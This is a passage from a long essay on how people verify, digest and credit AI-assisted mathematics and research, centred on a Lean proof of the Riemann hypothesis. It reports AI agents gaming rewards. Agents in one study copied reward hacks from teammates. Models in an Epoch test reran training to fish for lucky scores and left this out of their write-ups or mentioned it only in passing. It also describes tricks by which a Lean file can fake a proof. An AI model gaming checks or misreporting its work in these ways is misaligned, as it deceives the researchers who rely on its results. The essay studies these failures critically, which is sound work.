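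A different model is good at finding faults. On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo, who claimed to have proved the generalized hypothesis without AI. Torres gives its length as 940 pages. Within hours, readers using several AI models had reported problems in it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A person can check a model's objection by reading the page it concerns, but a model's approval of the whole draft gives them no particular place to look.

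One failed numerical test is enough to refute a general claim, but successful tests prove little. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A week before Alpöge's release, theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to a Lean library that confirms the Riemann hypothesis up to height 10⁸, meaning for zeros within that distance of the real axis. The library has 240 million lines, about fourteen times as much code as Alpöge's proof, and took 240,000 processor hours to build, or about 27 years on a single processor. It still does not prove anything about zeros beyond that height.

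In a re-derivation, someone who hasn't seen the solution solves the problem again, preferably by another method. Lamzouri's route to the result that two thirds of the zeta zeros lie on the critical line provided this kind of evidence. But two people who misread the question in the same way will agree on a wrong answer. In the lemma about squared differences, anyone who counted each pair twice would get 2*n*, even working independently.

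Experts notice problems nobody asked them to look for, such as a theorem that doesn't apply to the case. They are less reliable on long calculations. Schwartz's paper still contained a wrong formula after he had supervised and read it, and several of the experts who contributed to *TheoPhysEval* made mistakes in their own solutions.

Formal proof used to take far too much work for most research. According to Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) now provides instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. A formal proof may therefore be easier to get than a week of a specialist's time, but it doesn't replace the specialist,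 who can also judge whether the theorem is worth having.

### Why several models can miss the same error

Suppose two models each miss 10 of every 100 errors. If their misses were independent, they would both miss only about one. But if 5 of the 10 come from a convention that both models learned from the same textbooks, they will both miss at least those 5, and so will a third model that learned from the same books.

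Different companies train their models on much of the same published material, so the models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. In the black hole problem described earlier, Gemini and a model from another developer both used formulas for the wrong number of dimensions. Schwartz found that Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed the same terms. A false assumption in the brief can also cause shared errors, because every model that receives it may build on it. Checking by a different method therefore helps more than adding another model. A numerical test doesn't depend on what the models learned from a textbook, provided the director knows the right answer from another source.

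Agents also copy cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had passed, 94 percent of agents cheated, and 34 percent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems. With an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen none.

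This complicates the usual advice to keep failed attempts on file. The record of an honest failure helps the next agent, but the record of a rejected cheat may show it how to cheat. A director could keep the full record and show the agents only a note on why the attempt failed. Vaid's summary of the experiments leaves open whether such a note is safe.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean guarantees that a formal theorem follows from its *axioms*, the basic assumptions it accepts without proof. Langley points out that once the statement is right, it matters in principle only that a proof exists, not what it contains. Nobody has to read 17 million lines to know that the final theorem is true, but somebody does have to read the theorem to check that it states what was intended.

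The twin prime conjecture makes a good example. It says that however far you count, there is always a larger prime *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime, as with 11 and 13. In Lean, one could write it like this:

`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime`

In words, for every whole number *n* there is a whole number *p* such that *p* is larger than *n*, *and* *p* is prime, *and* *p* + 2 is prime. Now suppose an agent writes this instead:

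`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime`

The only change is an arrow, meaning "if … then", in place of the first "and". The statement now says that there is a *p* such that *if* *p* is larger than *n*, *then* *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. Zero always works as *p*, because it is never larger than *n*, and an "if … then" statement counts as true when its condition is false. For *n* = 1,000, the correct version can only be met by a real pair of primes, such as 1,019 and 1,021, but 0 is enough for the faulty one, so Lean will accept a one-line proof that has nothing to do with primes.

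A person can catch this by asking which *p* the proof uses. Another test is to replace "prime" with an impossible condition, such as "equal to its own successor". If the same proof still works, the statement was empty.

Mistakes in stating a theorem are dangerous when they make it easier to prove. Many others do no lasting harm because they make the statement false, so no valid proof of it will compile. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

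Such mistakes can go unnoticed in definitions far from the theorem itself. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard reports that the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and that he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the most exotic groups among them. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, because the theorem would then be false. It is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because if one entry accidentally covered every group, the theorem would still be true but worthless.

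Sometimes the formal theorem isn't the one in the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. The three papers it withdrew had no Lean code.

### Hidden gaps and faulty checkers

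A Lean file can also compile when a proof is missing. Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a proof and gives a warning, so that people can work on other parts first. An agent could also declare the theorem it needs as a new axiom. A short command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` uses. Ordinary mathematics needs only Lean's three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list requires an explanation.

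In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny demonstrates these tricks with seven tiny files that all build successfully. One is legitimate, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one presents 1 as a prime number. Listing the axioms exposes two of the fakes. Another gets through an ordinary build by skipping Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks each proof. The remaining three change a definition or a type, for example by giving a familiar symbol a different meaning. Their proofs are valid, so they pass every automatic check, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice the change.

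The kernel itself can have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded by strengthening the official kernel and supplying four others, so that anyone can check a proof with all of them. Under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner, Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and a formal proof that its checking method is consistent. Another, con-ron, is con-leche translated into a different programming language to guard against compiler bugs, which the two languages' compilers are unlikely to share.

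This is somewhat circular, since the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that is one reason to also keep using independently developed checkers. The danger has so far been theoretical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### How the Riemann proof was certified in a day

Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 as Lean code, with no paper for people to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They used four tests that Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

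1. *Is the statement right?* The formal Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
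4. *Is the proof valid?* Several checkers accepted it, including the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and others in different programming languages.

The checkers worked on an exported copy that couldn't run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

The statement is one line of Lean. It says that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the known "trivial" zeros, and the statement would be false if it didn't exclude them. It also excludes 1 because the zeta function has no ordinary value there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere.

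Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described this work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof appeared. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the definitions to make the theorem easier to prove, which is a great advantage over a project that has to write its own definitions.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his checks while they were still running. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists times of 28 minutes for the independent checker nanoda and just over three minutes for con-leche, both on large computers. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions. Another checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Someone had to read the programs' messages to learn that none of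 them had found an error.

The communities certified only the classical hypothesis. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, checked all five theorems in the release, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function. He printed each formal statement with an explanation of why it means what it should, and searched the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. He then compiled everything, confirmed that the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and ran the proof through Lean's kernel and nanoda. He finished by 21 November. Five days later he did much the same for the 76,000-line version, which passed all six kernels after about five hours.

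His explanations matter most for the *L*-functions, because Alpöge's release supplied those statements itself. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, two of them need a strict inequality to exclude zeros whose real part is 0. Without it, the statements would have been false and so impossible to prove. The mistake to look for was therefore an unneeded restriction. For example, a theorem about zeros up to height 10⁸ could pass every kernel and still leave infinitely many of the hypothesis's zeros uncovered.

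Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks, but the verdicts came from fixed programs rather than Claude's opinion of the proof, and both men published enough for others to repeat the checks. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, still requires a qualifying publication, a further wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to MoveTheNeedle.news.

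### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. Suppose an agent is working on a program that identifies birds in photographs, and reports that a new training method raises its accuracy from 92 to 94 percent. The program ran without errors and the numbers are real, but the method may still be useless. Some of the test photographs may also be in the training data, or the agent may have spent more time tuning the new method than the old one.

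The agent may also have tried 20 methods and reported only the best. If none of them has any effect, but each has a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 64 percent. The successful run looks the same whether the agent tried one method or 20, so the director has to know how many it tried.

The nearest thing to a formal check is to test the result on photographs the agent has never seen, using a measure of success fixed beforehand. Repeating the experiment from different random starting points shows how much of the gain is luck. Someone else can also rewrite the program from its description, which may expose a bug in the original. Each of these checks makes a false result less likely, but none is conclusive in the way a proof is.

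Interpreting data is harder still. Suppose a hospital's records show twice as many cases of a disease as the year before. An agent can calculate the increase correctly but blame a new outbreak when the hospital had started testing more people. Rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake. The person directing the agent needs to know enough about hospitals to ask for a fact that would differ between the two explanations, such as the share of tests that were positive. Wider testing would probably lower that share, while an outbreak would probably raise it.

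### Whether the result is new, and whose ideas it uses

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not that the result is new. The supposed solutions to ten Erdős problems in 2025, for example, were already in print. Checking for novelty means searching the literature, and a search can miss earlier work that uses different words. Someone who looked for lists of numbers that add up to zero might not find the lemma about squared differences, although statisticians have long known the same identity as a fact about variance.

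It therefore helps to search for the statement in the language of neighbouring fields, and for stronger theorems that would contain it as a special case. An AI model is well suited to this because it can rephrase the question in many vocabularies. The director still has to open any source it finds and read the theorem, since Aletheia once cited a real paper for a result that wasn't in it. A specialist may also recognize the result even if the model's search finds nothing.

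Attribution needs a similar search, but for the ideas in the proof. Alpöge saw that an argument in OpenAI's October release was a version of Stepanov's method, which no proof checker would have detected. A Lean file records which theorems a proof uses, but not who first proved them or where the idea of combining them came from. Rubinstein has begun to supply some of this missing information for the Riemann proof, with a census of the published results that its 17 million lines rely on.

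## Making machine results understandable

By the end of 21 November 2026, mathematicians could be confident that the Riemann hypothesis was true but had little idea why. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes. The mathematician Terence Tao calls the next stage *digestion*, which means turning a first proof into mathematics that other people can read, check and use.

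### The length of the Riemann proof

Cutts (2026) estimates in *AI is turning math into a science* that reading all 17 million lines of Alpöge's Lean code at an ordinary pace, without stopping to think about any of them, would take more than 13 working years.

A written version also existed, but Alpöge didn't release it. He said that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate. Three days later he admitted that the number was a joke, as Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The text was about 60,000 pages long. He couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he had let it grow because he finds big numbers funny, and he bet that most of it would prove unnecessary. Forshaw still gave the larger figure on 4 December in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*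 (2026).

He was right that most of the proof was unnecessary. McBurnett reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 300,000 lines and added a reading guide. The shortened proof of 25 November that Rubinstein checked has 76,000 lines. At the pace Cutts assumes, about ten lines a minute, someone could read it in 16 working days.

A reader might not understand much of a proof written in Lean. A single line can tell the computer to find a step by automatic search, so the reader learns that the step works but not how. Shortening a proof this way can make it harder to follow.

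### From a first proof to a usable one

Digestion usually starts with a search for the main idea. Bartosz Naskręcki built an illustrated atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides it into fourteen components and sums it up in three steps:

1. *An estimate about primes.* The proof studies sums over prime powers, which fluctuate around their expected values. It shows that a suitable combination of these fluctuations stays below roughly √*x* throughout certain long stretches of numbers, such as from ten thousand to a million. These stretches can start as far out as one likes.
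2. *No zeros to the right of the line.* Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the fluctuations. A zero with real part 3/4 would add one that grows like *x*^(3/4). When *x* is 100 million, that is a million, while √*x* is only ten thousand, and the gap keeps widening. Sooner or later the wave would break through the ceiling from the first step, so there can be no such zero.
3. *No zeros to the left either.* The nontrivial zeros come in mirror pairs. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7, which the second step rules out.

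The second and third steps use well-understood methods. All the difficulty is in the first step, so readers looking for what is new can go straight to it.

The next task is to remove unnecessary steps from the proof. Lean makes this safer than on paper, because anyone can delete a lemma or replace it with a simpler one and have the computer check whether the rest still holds. A model can repeat this thousands of times, which may be why the Riemann proof shrank so quickly.

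Connecting a result to known mathematics often helps one state it better. The lemma about squared differences applied only to numbers that add up to zero, but a similar formula works for every list. For any *n* numbers, the squared differences between pairs add up to *n* times the sum of the squares, minus the square of the total. For 1, 2 and 3, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 6, and 3 × 14 − 6² is also 6.

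*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) calls the final form of this process *canonicalization*. Mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, find "its right proof rather than its first proof", and put it in the textbooks. This will be a big job for the Riemann proof, which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (comment cited by Torres).

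Someone also has to write the proof up for a reader. Tao finds that AI-written mathematics is close to flawless in spelling and grammar but often dwells on trivialities and hurries past the new idea. A model may also remove useful signs of where a human author struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

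Tao adds that authors can help readers by describing their false starts, whereas AI tools show little of how they reached a result. Claude's account of the zeta run is an exception because it describes failed ideas and bad advice, but few people outside the AI companies have the logs needed to write such an account.

According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer recommends that when AI has helped with a paper, authors try to break the argument, trace its sources, rewrite it in their own words, and disclose any AI use that materially affected the mathematics. Rewriting is a good test of whether they understand the proof, because it is hard to put an argument into your own words if you can't follow it.

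Tracing sources credits earlier mathematicians and helps the reader. Because Alpöge said that his proof derives from Stepanov's method, a student can start with Stepanov's argument, where the multiplicity is much easier to see. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI that the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026, asks authors to actively look for such sources. If they can't attribute an idea properly, they should say so in the paper.

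### Tao's case for rewarding digestion

Tao describes what mathematicians want from solving problems as a chain of five stages: people solve a problem, verify the solution, explain it, get other mathematicians to accept and use it, and finally make it part of the standard theory. He argues that producing as many solutions as possible isn't enough, because many would be wrong. Verifying them isn't enough either, because a computer can verify a proof that nobody understands.

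In the past, one could judge progress by solved problems alone, because solving a hard problem usually required inventing a technique, which students then learned and other mathematicians applied elsewhere. AI can solve a problem without giving people a technique to learn and reuse. Tao cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target.

He predicts a move from *proof scarcity* to *proof abundance*, in which unread work piles up at every later stage. OpenAI's October release, for example, contained 722 manuscripts. If two referees each spent a week on every manuscript, the reviews would take about 30 person-years.

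Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less prestige to being first and more to explaining, refereeing and canonicalizing results. He points out that AI depends on this work too, because models learned mathematics from theories that people spent centuries putting in order.

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch go further in an essay that McBurnett discusses. They compare mathematics to a city that uses gold as money, until strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone that makes as much gold as anyone wants. There is then little point in fighting over gold, and eventually nobody accepts it as payment. They expect recognition to go instead to exposition, teaching and synthesis, which traditionally earned little. (Etingof consults part-time for Anthropic but notes that his views are older than the job.)

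The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy would be hard to put into practice. It is usually clear who first proved a theorem and when, but it may take years to see whether an explanation helped anyone. If universities counted expository papers, people could have models write them by the thousand, and Goodhart's law would apply again. Citations and adoption in courses would be better evidence, but they come too late for a young mathematician who needs a job next year. Tao says he isn't proposing a full programme.

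His one definite rule is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper attribution. Under this rule, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. The Riemann proof was therefore incomplete when Alpöge released it.

Yet the release allowed people outside Anthropic to start digesting it. If Alpöge had waited until he could give the talk, Naskręcki and Rubinstein would have had nothing to explain. The rule makes more sense for journals, where publication suggests that the work is finished, than for raw code that its author openly describes as unreadable.

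### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede take a harder line. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word.
2. They can do this because, in principle, a mathematician can go back and check a proof alone.
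3. For this, a proof has to be intelligible, so that experts can grasp its ideas, and shareable, so that they can pass those ideas on.
4. AI proofs like Alpöge's don't give people this kind of insight.
5. So they don't do what proofs are for.

De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that human proofs often contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The usual explanation of why mathematicians can still rely on them is that someone could, in principle, turn each one into a complete formal proof. On this view formal proof is the ideal, and De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians may now want to reconsider that ideal.

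The argument is weakest in the move from the second premise to the third, because a proof can provide certainty without being understandable. Anyone with a large enough computer can check the Riemann proof without taking the word of Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. They have to trust the machine and the checking programs, but someone who reads a long proof on paper has to trust their own concentration over hundreds of pages.

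The proof can't provide insight in that state, and De Toffoli and Duede's argument is stronger on this point. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had said much the same a year before the proof appeared. Cutts recounts that when Ellenberg was asked about the possibility of a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he said that it wouldn't count as a proof and that "I just don't care that that exists".

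Cuts disagrees, because a proof that Lean has checked is still evidence that the theorem is true. Knowing that a theorem is true is very useful on its own, since many other theorems assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers whose guarantee depended on that hypothesis. Eric Bach later worked out how many trial values are enough, about 106,000 for a 100-digit number. Both results now hold without that assumption, even if nobody ever understands the proof of the hypothesis.

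Another reply is that mathematicians have already accepted proofs that hardly anyone has read in full. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills well over 10,000 journal pages. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues that mathematics adapted its standard of proof to earlier technology and so moved closer to the natural sciences, which accept careful experiments as well as theory.

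The classification is only a partial precedent. Every page of it had an author who understood it, and specialists could explain the overall strategy. Alpöge knew how his proof began but, by his own account, was out of his depth towards the end.

An older case supports De Toffoli and Duede. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini came close to proving that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. His argument took 500 pages and had little influence for 25 years, largely because so few mathematicians were willing to read it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824.

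The fourth premise may also stop being true. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* suggests that instead of writing "the proof is left to the reader", mathematicians could include a request for a model to supply the missing argument, in one form for people and another for a proof checker. If models can explain the Riemann proof piece by piece, the objection applies to the code Alpöge released in November but not to the version students eventually learn.

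### How much of the digestion models can do

Models did much of the work in the first ten days. Rubinstein directed Claude, Codex and Gemini as they wrote a guide to the proof for the zeta function. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. According to McBurnett, Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a 73-page account that states exactly which steps it takes on trust.

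Models also helped people check a human proof. About ninety people and their coding agents formalized Alessandro Masullo's draft, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis it was meant to prove. A journal would have needed months or years to do the same.

The second batch of First Proof also provides some evidence on the quality of AI writing. It contained ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, and experts graded the answers for exposition as well as correctness. Tao reports that on seven of the ten, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The models date from May, so his criticism of AI exposition may already be partly out of date, and he expects them to improve. He used AI himself to turn his lecture slides into the essay.

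However, the hard part of the Riemann proof, its main inequality, is still largely unexplained. Rubinstein's guide, which he describes as a work in progress, derives the hypothesis from this inequality and reduces the inequality to thirteen further statements, but it proves none of them outright. Readers still have to rely on Lean for the inequality itself.

A proof can sometimes be used before people understand it. The company Axiom had already extended the method to a wider family of functions by the end of November, although its result assumes three published theorems without proving them. If models can keep reusing arguments this way, people will have less practical reason to work through them, and mathematicians will have to defend that work mainly on the grounds that they want to understand.

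A model can write the explanation of a result, but people still have to read it, ask questions and decide whether it satisfies them. Better models could make this much faster. Torres notes that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years, which may prove too pessimistic given how much happened in ten days. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

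## Measuring what the human added

The simplest definition of what a person added to a result is the difference between that result and what the model would have produced without them. Economists call this difference a *marginal contribution*. If a model solves a problem 60 percent of the time by itself, and always solves it with a mathematician's help, her marginal contribution is 40 percentage points.

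### Why the shares are hard to divide

Marginal contributions don't have to add up to the whole. Suppose neither a mathematician nor an AI model can solve a problem alone, but together they always do. Without her, the chance of success falls from 100 percent to zero, so she seems to have contributed everything. The same is true of the model, so their marginal contributions add up to 200 percent.

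The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this in 1953. If the participants joined the project one at a time, each could be credited with the improvement when they arrived. A participant's *Shapley value* is the average of that credit over all possible orders. In this example, whoever comes second gets all the credit, and each comes second half the time, so they get half each. If the model alone would instead succeed 60 percent of the time, the mathematician adds nothing when she comes first and 40 percentage points when she comes second. Her average is 20 points, so she gets 0.2 of the credit and the model gets 0.8.

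| Model alone | Person alone | Both together | Person's marginal contribution | Person's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 points | 50 points |
| 60% | 0% | 100% | 40 points | 20 points |
| 95% | 0% | 100% | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 60% | 0% | 50% | −10 points | −5 points |

The mathematician could do the same work in the first three rows. Her share shrinks because the model gets better, so a share measured with one model may be wrong for the next.

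In the last row she makes things worse, which can happen to people who are good at their jobs. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who combines their own judgement with an AI system's but forgets that both rest partly on the same information. For example, if she and the system learned a convention from the same textbook, she may count the system's agreement with her as a second piece of evidence. In this theory, a good enough AI system does better alone than with such a person, but someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would always add something.

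The division also depends on who counts as a participant. Suppose one person builds the harness, another steers the run, and the project would fail without any one of these two people and the model. Each of the three then gets a third, so the people together get two thirds, whereas one person doing both jobs would get half.

A contributor's Shapley value also depends on which outcome is being measured. Schwartz could have done his physics calculation alone in three to five months, while the models he first asked for the whole paper all failed. If the outcome is a finished paper with no deadline, his Shapley value is 100 percent and Claude's is zero. If the paper has to be finished within two weeks, neither could have done it alone, so each gets 50 percent.

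Sometimes the model supplies the main idea and people work out the details. Feng and colleagues describe a paper on how gas molecules that repel one another can occupy a network. The model, Aletheia, provided the overall strategy, and two mathematicians, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, turned it into a rigorous proof. In places they kept only Aletheia's statements and found the proofs themselves.

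### Models without a person

To measure what a person adds, a study needs results from a model alone and from the same model working with the person. Several recent studies report results from a model alone but compare them with what people achieved on the same question, a different but still informative comparison.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The published technique, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

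Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck. Fable 5 described its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up left this out and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing, so the researchers had to check everything. They gave the models no help with the task, but without their checks Fable 5's useless method would have passed for an advance.

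Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did not fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reconstruction of the technique, and Claude Fable 5.1 began a reconstruction but stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out are still difficult for models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents a less clearly defined job. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days on each, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a further budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the resulting papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

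The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every fault in their computing setup, although most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on such faults. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments that couldn't settle the question. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

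People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. None of this changed the direction of the research. An experienced director might have stopped the first agent at hour five and sent it back to its other hypotheses. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test that, so their study shows where a person might have helped but not how much.

### Replacing the director

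*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to measuring directing itself. It divided the work on eight machine-learning problems between a researcher, who designed experiments and interpreted the results, and a coding agent, which ran the experiments. The coding agent was always Claude Opus 4.8, and it was not told whether it was working for a person or a model. The researcher was one of 20 models or one of 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each attempt had at most 40 hours on one processor.

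Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much processor time each researcher needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the average cost. At that rate, Claude would have needed about 17 hours to match an expert who needed all 40. The estimate is rough because there were only eight problems, and the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

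On problems like these, a project would probably do better with a strong model in charge than with an expert working unaided. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to plan their experiments, though many normally would. The problems came ready-made, with a numerical score and quick feedback, whereas the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide what counted as an answer. This difference may explain why the two studies suggest opposite conclusions. But Opus 5.5 is also newer than Opus 4.8, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

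These results will date quickly, because the efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured has doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025. Final scores, which ignore how long the model took, have doubled only about every 15 months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

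Models still have trouble with the wider range of tasks in a research job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors and four other models, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

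None of these studies included a person and a strong model directing together, which is how Schwartz and Alpöge worked. Randomized studies of AI at work often don't fill this gap either. A study that withholds AI from some participants measures what AI adds to people's work, but measuring what people add would require a comparison group in which AI works alone.

An experiment could measure what the human added by giving a model the same computing budget for each of a set of unpublished problems and having an expert steer a randomly chosen half of the runs. This would use up a lot of problems. Feng and colleagues point out that research problems are "single use", because a model with internet access can look up a solution once it is online. If steering raised the success rate from 40 to 60 percent, the experiment would need about 100 problems in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting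 the difference by the usual statistical standard.

### Why famous proofs don't settle it

One problem may need an expert even if hundreds of others don't. Alpöge recognized the method that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis grew out of and guided Claude for weeks, so the proof may have needed him. But the person in charge of the run on zeta zeros mostly sent encouragement, and OpenAI got most of its October results from single prompts.

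The zeta run is the closest thing to a test of what Alpöge added, because it began as an unguided attempt on the Riemann hypothesis itself, and that attempt failed. But it took place in the summer, before OpenAI had published the argument Alpöge started from. The model may also have been weaker, and nobody has controlled for the amount of computing. Even a fair comparison with an unguided run would not show whether the proof needed Alpöge in particular or just an expert in the field.

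Successes are also a biased sample. Feng and colleagues explain that three of their papers came from lucky outcomes in a wider test of research problems, and that their systems made no progress alone on most of those problems. In one of the three papers, Aletheia calculated a family of constants in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. A reader who knew about that paper but not the failures would think people unnecessary.

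The first batch of First Proof allows a fairer comparison, because several teams tried the same ten problems over the same eight days in February 2026. OpenAI gave its model some human guidance, which it did not disclose in detail, and Feng and colleagues understand that experts accept five of its solutions. Aletheia received only the problem statements, word for word. Most of the experts judged six of its solutions correct, counting the better of two runs on each problem. The guided system did no better than the unguided one, but the companies also used different models and amounts of computing, and a difference of one problem out of ten is too small to support a conclusion.

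Extra computing can easily be mistaken for human help. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 5 percent chance of working, and a person keeps saying "try again" until the model has made 60 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 95 percent. That is 90 percentage points higher than for a single attempt, but the person has added nothing over a short script that starts 60 attempts. A fair test of a human director therefore has to give the unguided model as much computing as the guided one.

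The seventh First Proof problem shows what computation can do without human guidance. Aletheia used about ten times as much computation on it as on any earlier problem. One run produced a seriously flawed solution, and the other produced a correct one that Feng and colleagues consider good enough to publish.

More computing doesn't always help, though. Google's Deep Think used about twice as much computing as Aletheia, with the same base model, on 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, and got eight right. This comparison favours Aletheia because it leaves out any problem that only Deep Think could solve. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a bigger budget would hardly have helped them, but a person telling them to keep exploring might have.

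### What a useful answer costs

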